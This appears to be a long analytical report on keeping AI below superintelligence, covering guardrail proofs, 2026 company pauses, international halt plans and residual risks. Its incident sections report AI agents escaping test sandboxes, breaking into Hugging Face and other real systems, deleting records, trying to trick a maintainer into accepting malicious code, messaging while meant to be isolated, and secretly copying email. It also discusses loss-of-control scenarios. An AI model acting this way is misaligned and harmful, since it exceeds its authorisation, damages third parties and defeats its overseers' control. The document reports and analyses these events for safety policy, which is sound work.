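$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

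The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the small share depends on errors being nearly independent, and a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that always underrated the harm done by flattery might make all 10,000 errors because of one flaw. If one predictor in a hundred had that flaw, the share would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be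 much more common if harmful errors correspond to changes that the training objective barely penalises.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training includes no signal about consequences, so nothing directly steers it toward the dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but nobody has tested this assumption about training on a full system. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the value correct.

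Even if every assumption holds, the argument covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. It does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through specially written queries, or agents that somebody builds around the Predictor.

Much of the system does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list what the conversion of text into facts and claims must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm and leave empirical validation to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), Bengio's organisation in Montreal, announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. This would usefully test how well a Predictor estimates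 harm, but most of the product's ability would come from a commercial model to which the safety argument doesn't apply.

### Which proposals keep AI below superintelligence

Superintelligence depends on what a system can do, so a predictor that answered virtually every question better than a large group of experts would be superintelligent even if it never acted. By that standard, only some of these proposals set an upper limit on capability.

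| Proposal | Limits the range of tasks | Limits independent action | Stays below superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose systems like AlphaFold | Yes | Often | Yes, one system at a time |
| Bounded AI | Yes | Only outside the domain | Yes, if the zone exists and nobody joins the systems together |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | In each specialist | No | No |
| Drexler's services | In each service | In many services | No |
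| Tool AI | No | Yes | No |
| Scientist AI | No | Yes, until somebody adds agent software | No |

Drexler intends his services to reach superintelligent levels, and he expects automated research to improve all of them continually. SAI could learn to beat people at any human task, so it would fall short of superintelligence only until it had learned to do so. Karnofsky's tool and Bengio's Predictor are meant to make a very capable system passive, and neither proposal limits how capable that system can become.

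Passivity might still prevent the worst accidents, because a system without goals has no reason to resist its operators. It protects much less against people misusing the system's answers. A weapon design is just as dangerous when a person, rather than the system, builds the weapon, and a superintelligent tool would give its owner more power than a human-level agent would.

Passivity is also easier to undo than narrowness. To turn a general predictor into an agent, a developer only has to write software that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries that action out. The same software would not turn AlphaFold into a general agent, because AlphaFold can only make predictions about molecules.

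## Whether developers and governments would keep to a limit

A limit on capability lasts only while the people who could remove it choose to keep it, or while someone stops them from removing it. One company might hold back alone, the leading companies might hold back together, or governments might force them to. Rivals can make a lone company's restraint pointless within months, while secret projects and better algorithms can undermine a treaty between governments over years.

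### Stopping alone

If a company caps its models at human level and its rivals don't, it will probably lose customers, investors and staff to them. The rivals then build superintelligence anyway, perhaps less carefully. The same argument applies to countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

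This argument assumes that the rivals will race whatever the company does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, questions that assumption with an example about two countries. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if the rival does, but the eventual risk is 10 percent if neither rushes.

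Suppose a country values extinction at 0 and survival in a world it leads at 1. If its rival rushes, letting the rival win is worth at most 0.4, so the country does better to rush too. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth $0.9m$, where $m$ is the value of the world the two countries would then share. Waiting is better if $m$ is above about 0.56.

Each country therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. A stag hunt is easier to solve because neither side gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. But Carlsmith warns that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless and may not want an agreement.

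Limiting itself alone can also make sense for a company that is well ahead, since it can use its lead to work on safety until the others catch up. A limit is also easier to keep if it costs the company little. Each more capable model costs far more than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks a slower pace would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports his view, and also that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced a training delay. Investors clearly didn't panic, but the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, because a broker recommended the shares that same day.

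### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change removed a conditional limit on development and made competition a reason, under company policy, not to pause.

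In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown or promise one.

OpenAI's pauses in training only delayed it. In August, the company stopped some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company paused again in September, after a model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. During that pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training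 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

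In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This did not set a limit on capability, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to users.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he mainly asked for oversight and coordination. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

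On 30 November, Amodei published a second part and announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

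These actions show that a leading company will stop for days or weeks when it distrusts its own systems, even while its rivals keep going, but none of them sets an upper limit on what a company's models may do. Pressure from staff may make longer pauses more likely. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

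### Stopping together

A few companies could agree on a limit far more easily than the world's governments. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown might count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. A private agreement would also not bind a company that refused to sign.

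The two companies' November proposals therefore depend on shared rules, although only Amodei explains how the government would enforce them. He wants a law that requires risk assessments before both training and release, independent audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Under his proposal, regulators would choose a capability threshold and could forbid the training or use of models above it until the developer has suitable safeguards.

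Amodei also proposes a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. For about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for some safety work. He compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow the feedback loop without capping how capable AI eventually becomes. If each model still improved on the last by the same amount, four 90-day waits would add about a year to the time needed for four generations.

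OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods improve. Before moving to the next level of capability, a company would have to prove that its safeguards work at that level. The proposal would allow some superintelligence from the start, so it would not keep AI at human level.

The tiers need a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is calculated from the prediction loss. The loss of 0.69 in the earlier example corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they calculate it differently. Perplexity would also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, because it measures how well a model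 predicts text.

### Three plans for governments

Governments can make companies stop, but they then face the same problem with one another. Three plans address it in detail. Aguirre sets out his limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an international halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the third plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as a scenario it recommends rather than predicts.

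| | Aguirre | MIRI halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The US and China each decide not to build superintelligence | Leaders accept that the risk is extreme; smaller steps can come first | Alarming events in the late 2020s lead the US to offer China a deal |
| Limit | $10^{27}$ operations behind any output, at up to $10^{20}$ a second | $10^{24}$ operations of training; approval needed above $10^{22}$ | A ceiling on ability that both countries raise together |
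| Verification | Security features in chips; companies report use above $10^{25}$ operations | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers | Inspected data centres and open research |
| Exit | A deliberate public decision, based on much better understanding of AI | Safety methods with a record of years and wide agreement that they work | Great confidence that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040 |

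### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

The chips could help enforce Aguirre's limits on training and running AI systems. A chip might work only in a known location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renews its licence. Very few companies can make these chips, so governments would need those companies' cooperation rather than surveillance of everyone who uses a computer.

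The caps might prevent a runaway, but they are high enough to permit a very large collective of human-level copies. On the earlier assumptions about how much computation an AI worker needs, one connected system running at Aguirre's maximum speed could run 50 million workers. With the corrections for reasoning tokens and a larger model, it could still run a million.

Aguirre accepts that unless a computing cap is quite low, it is unlikely to stop dangerous AGI, so he also proposes liability rules. The strictest would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and a victim could claim the full amount from any company involved. In some cases, executives would face criminal charges. A developer could qualify for the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive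 or reliably controllable.

Legislators could adopt these liability rules faster than they could build a regulator, and the rules would push companies towards the limited systems that Aguirre favours. But a company that expects to be first to superintelligence may not care about lawsuits, and victims could not get compensation if a catastrophe destroyed the courts. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, and wants licensing to take over once regulators are ready.

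### The halt proposed by MIRI researchers

Scher and colleagues set their limit on training computation at a thousandth of Aguirre's because they want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were each trained with four to five times as much computation as the limit allows. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

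Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs $5\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the 16 chips would need about four years to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations, so a small hidden cluster is no great danger at first.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better general-purpose algorithms. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor for compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. If a country openly broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its projects.

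One objection to a halt is that tracking researchers and centralising computers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that a race would be worse, because it would put superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is neither, the halt gives governments surveillance powers without preventing a greater concentration of power.

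In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected the halt to work if countries adopted it then. They also warned that once AI can do much of AI research, inspectors must control what people run as well as what they train. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a halt that starts now might need those more intrusive controls from the beginning.

### Plan A

Plan A is the only one of the three that aims to keep AI at about the level of the best human experts for a long time. In the scenario, the US and China pause development, agree on security measures and resume in January 2030. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived that year. The two countries raise the ceiling on AI ability together until the mid-2030s, then stop at the level of top human geniuses. Over the following years, millions to billions of these systems work on alignment research and other problems while confined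 to guarded data centres.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes how verification would work. Inspectors would control the few factories that can make AI chips and trace existing chips through evidence such as customer records and power use. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. These would go to data centres that the other side can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take another one to two years to develop.

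Companies must also publish their research. *total research transparency would be nice* treats this as central to the plan, because each side can then see what the other is doing and object. Carlsmith points out that an international body can't judge whether a new system is safe without seeing how it works, and that neither government would trust such a body to keep its secrets from the other. Publishing everything would remove this problem, but it would also end the American lead.

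The pause is meant to be temporary. Treaties tend to collapse, and the planners estimate that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips could reach superintelligence in somewhat over a decade, so they want to finish the alignment work before then. In the story, people become very confident around 2040 that the AI systems are aligned and give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander thinks it could wait until 2100 if necessary.

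Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better monitoring gives neither country a reason to stay in the deal when its leaders or relative power change. Each country must also trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and whoever settles disputes. According to the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different criticism, which is that the agreement settles little beyond openness. Countries would still have to bargain over which training methods to ban, and the most powerful ones would have the most influence. The ceiling is therefore less firm than it sounds, because the two governments would have to renegotiate it throughout the 2030s.

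### How a fixed computing limit erodes

A legal limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve, just as a limit on a single model's training does. If the original limit is $C_0$ and algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, then after $t$ years the limit permits an effective compute of

$$C_{\text{eff}}(t)=C_0\,g^{t}$$

measured by what the computation could have achieved at the start. To keep effective compute constant, regulators would have to divide the limit by $g$ every year.

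| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute permitted after 3 years | After 5 years | What a $10^{24}$ limit must fall to after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times | 19 times | $5\times10^{22}$ |
| 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | $4\times10^{21}$ |
| 6 times | 216 times | 7,776 times | $1.3\times10^{20}$ |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | $10^{19}$ |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range means gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the sixfold rate is slightly above it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold estimate, which covers all stages of training.

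At the threefold rate, the MIRI limit would permit as much effective compute after just over six years as Aguirre's does at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computation. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

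Lowering the limit each year would work for a while, but regulators would have to monitor ever smaller machines. At the threefold rate, one H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring, and inspecting them all seems impractical. Regulators would also need to know how good the best algorithms are, which is difficult if some of the research is secret.

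Better algorithms also help those who cheat. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a secret project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in little more than two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. In a real pause it would probably take longer, because algorithm research needs large experiments, which the pause would restrict. AI systems that do research could shorten the time. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be fairly confident in a pause of a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer, but that decades would be much harder.

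Plan A keeps algorithm research public, which carries a risk. One critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban researchers from sharing new methods, because somebody might publish an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was open to stricter rules if governments would support them, but thought limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could still run it in secret.

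### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A limit may also make the eventual jump larger. Suppose governments hold training at $10^{24}$ operations for five years while companies keep buying chips, until one can afford a run of $10^{27}$. If the limit then collapses, training compute could rise a thousandfold at once. If algorithms have also become 243 times as efficient by then, effective compute would rise 243,000-fold. At today's growth of about tenfold a year, the same increase would take more than five years, which would give people time to notice problems on the way.

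Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this argument to Plan A, in which the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By one estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

A follow-up to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold change in computing power changes the speed of research by a factor of six, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8. If computing power grew ten-thousandfold by 2040, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take between two hours and two and a half days. The estimate probably does not hold over so large an increase, since some steps in research have to happen one after another. But even a month would leave very little time to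 respond.

Plan A proposes to enforce the deal through mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the US. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other could disable the violator's chips and destroy its data centres.

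Forethought doubts that a country would carry out a threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. To stop the US from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. A few days of hesitation might be too long. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike, but the same reluctance would weaken this deal, which is safe only if each side believes the other would strike in response to cheating.

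The alternative is to ban new chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the deal fails, less hardware is then available for rapid progress. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and the resulting models may be harder to monitor because they may no longer reason in readable text. Forethought leans towards starting this way, since governments can add chips later but would struggle to destroy chips they already have. AI Futures Project considers this approach one of the few plans that might rival its own.

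### The case for preparing to stop, and the case against

Carlsmith makes a more modest proposal than any of these plans, which is to build the ability to slow AI development before deciding whether to use it. Safety work takes time, and in some realistic scenarios developers won't have enough unless they slow down. Anyone who rejects all restraint has no plan for those scenarios. The means of restraint, such as chip monitoring and rules for approving new systems, take years to prepare, so they may not be ready when needed if work on them starts only after there is proof of danger.

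He is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation. An aviation authority can certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve each new system based on evidence from its developer. Restraint would then apply at every new level of capability, rather than as one long pause. International restraint is much harder, but he thinks political will could change quickly once AI visibly transforms people's lives. He notes that countries have managed efforts as large as the Second World War.

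Carlsmith also thinks restraint could do harm. A body strong enough to enforce a global limit could abuse its power, and democracies that slow down could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Delay also has downsides, though he estimates a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A reduction of that size is easy to achieve in the first few years, when the easiest safety problems are still unsolved, but harder later.

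Many opponents don't accept that AI poses such a risk, but they also have objections that would apply even if it did. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. A large laboratory can spread the fixed cost of audits over one family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Amodei replies that the rules should cover only developers whose models are the most capable or close to it, but he hasn't said where the line is, so small companies still have reason to worry.

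The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. Some opponents of a slowdown also stand to gain from their position. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales.

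The US government publicly opposes restraint. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and the accord he signed with the companies that day was voluntary. All three plans need American leadership or at least consent, so none can begin until this position changes.

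## Risks that remain below superintelligence

Even if governments agreed on a limit and kept to it, AI near human level could do a great deal of harm. People already break into computers, run secret police forces and start wars with ordinary human ability. AI systems that matched them could do the same work more cheaply and in far greater numbers. How much a limit helps depends on what each harm requires. Some harms need expert skill in one subject or freedom to act, while others need only a large supply of cheap, obedient workers.

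### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to test whether models can take it over. The attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

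Nobody defended these networks, the model started with access to them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended company. But the result still matters because many real organisations have weak defences.

UK AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025, it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Models have continued to improve since. In a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

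A cap at human level would leave most of this risk in place, because a human expert can already carry out the simulated attack. AI mainly changes how much an attack costs and how many can happen at once. Developers would also struggle to limit this skill without limiting others. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

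A cap would also have to cover open-weight models. UK AISI found that the best of these trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If only the leading companies stopped, anyone could download an equally skilled model about half a year later and remove its safeguards.

AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, citing USA Today, reports that the FBI warned in November that hackers were already using an AI-driven program to automate break-ins.

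### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and AI may help much less with the practical part. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

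The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 did so with AI (5.2 percent) and five of 76 without it (6.6 percent).

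So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the group with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and the AI group also got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a modest one.

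Studies of work on paper or at a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI outperformed experts on several tests, although the models alone often did better. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The effects are probably smaller in the laboratory because beginners can't recognise a model's mistakes and don't learn manual skills well from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

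Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and comes first. Experts already have the manual skills and can tell good advice from bad. The trial's models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The knowledge involved is expert-level but covers a small field, so a cap on general ability would have to be far below human level to remove it. Leaving the subject out of the training data is more direct. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective, though further training might undo the effect (*Updates on AISI's work*).

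### AI systems that acted without permission

In 2026, AI systems also attacked real organisations when nobody had told them to. The most serious case began during an OpenAI test of cyber skills. Agents left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers and copied private test data. AND Magazine cites an estimate by METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part.

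IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customer data or services. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, and that OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI disputes the accusations as the state presents them.

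Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records. Anthropic notified those affected. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

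AISI had a similar incident. In 10 of 122 test runs in July, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI shut the tests down within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no resulting harm, according to its *Incident Report*. Seven months earlier, no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

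In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

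The models in these incidents were expert at one skill, persistent and free to act, but nowhere near superintelligent. The conditions were unusual, because the testers had set hacking tasks and switched off the normal safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but even rare behaviour will occur many times over enough runs. The first three incidents Anthropic found took place in 6 of roughly 141,000 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 43 with such behaviour.

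Better training seems to help, but not enough. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A limit on autonomy would address this risk directly, whereas a cap on skill would help only if it were set well below today's models.

### Whether human-level systems could take lasting control

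These incidents were all temporary. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The fear is that such a situation could become permanent.

The argument that human-level systems could achieve this relies on their numbers and speed. A developer might run more than a hundred thousand copies that never sleep. Small groups of people have seized whole countries without superhuman ability, and copies of one model might cooperate more easily than human conspirators do. AND Magazine reports that in July, 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet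 with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

A rogue AI below superintelligence would find it much harder to keep control than to cause damage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Almost no home or office computer could run such a model, so rogue copies would need data centres, which people own and can switch off. They would also need power stations and chip factories, which take years to build, and thinking faster does little to shorten that time. Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so a defence that stops one copy should stop most of them.

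The agents in 2026 also gave no sign of seeking lasting control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and OpenAI described its agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. But a system could still do permanent damage while pursuing a short-term goal.

Human-level systems could probably cause enormous disruption, but they would struggle to stay in control while people ran the physical economy and the armed forces. This protection weakens as people hand those jobs to AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes, as a possibility rather than a forecast, a war in which countries give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. One automatic response triggers the next until almost everyone is dead. The scenario requires neither a superintelligence nor a rebellion by machines.

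### Concentration of power

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse an order. If AI did their work, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. The systems would only need to be ordinarily competent, numerous and obedient. Making AI follow its owner's instructions reliably reduces the risk of accidents but makes this risk worse.

Surveillance is an example. Suppose 100 million people each send 50 messages a day. At five seconds per message, a government would need about 870,000 full-time officers to read them all. If the messages average 20 tokens, they total 100 billion tokens a day. The training machines in the earlier estimate of AI workers could read them in about half an hour, even running a model five times as large as that estimate first assumed.

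Companies could gain the same independence. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies automate mining and manufacturing until they no longer depend on the outside economy, and then enter armed conflict with governments. This scenario would require capable robots as well as human-level AI, so it is further off than mass surveillance.

Under a cap on capability, no owner could use superintelligence to leave every rival far behind, but an owner could still run more copies of a human-level system than anyone else. If governments enforced the cap by licensing a few companies or data centres, they would also decide who had access to most of the world's AI workers.

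### Displacement of workers

AI can replace people without being better than them if it is good enough and costs less. Suppose a system generates 100 tokens a second, of which 10 are usable output. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens generated, it costs $3.60 an hour. Such a system would put heavy downward pressure on wages for work it could do as well as people, even if AI never improved again.

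Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. This may be because companies cut back on hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff. If so, the damage would show up slowly in total employment, and there would eventually be fewer experienced workers.

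Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The gap probably means that people still do the parts of the job that limit output. Employers then have less reason to cut staff than the gain in coding suggests.

Capping AI at human level would do little to protect jobs, because most jobs need no more than human ability. A cap well below expert level might protect skilled professionals while leaving routine office work open to automation. Narrow systems would replace people more gradually, since somebody has to build and sell one for each kind of work.

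### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any attack or seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman summarise it as the risk that humanity slowly loses control over large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture.

One argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI supplied most of the labour, a government could tax data centres rather than wages, and it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Some states that depend on oil revenue already have this problem. Each decision to replace an official with AI could look sensible, because the AI would be cheaper and more patient.

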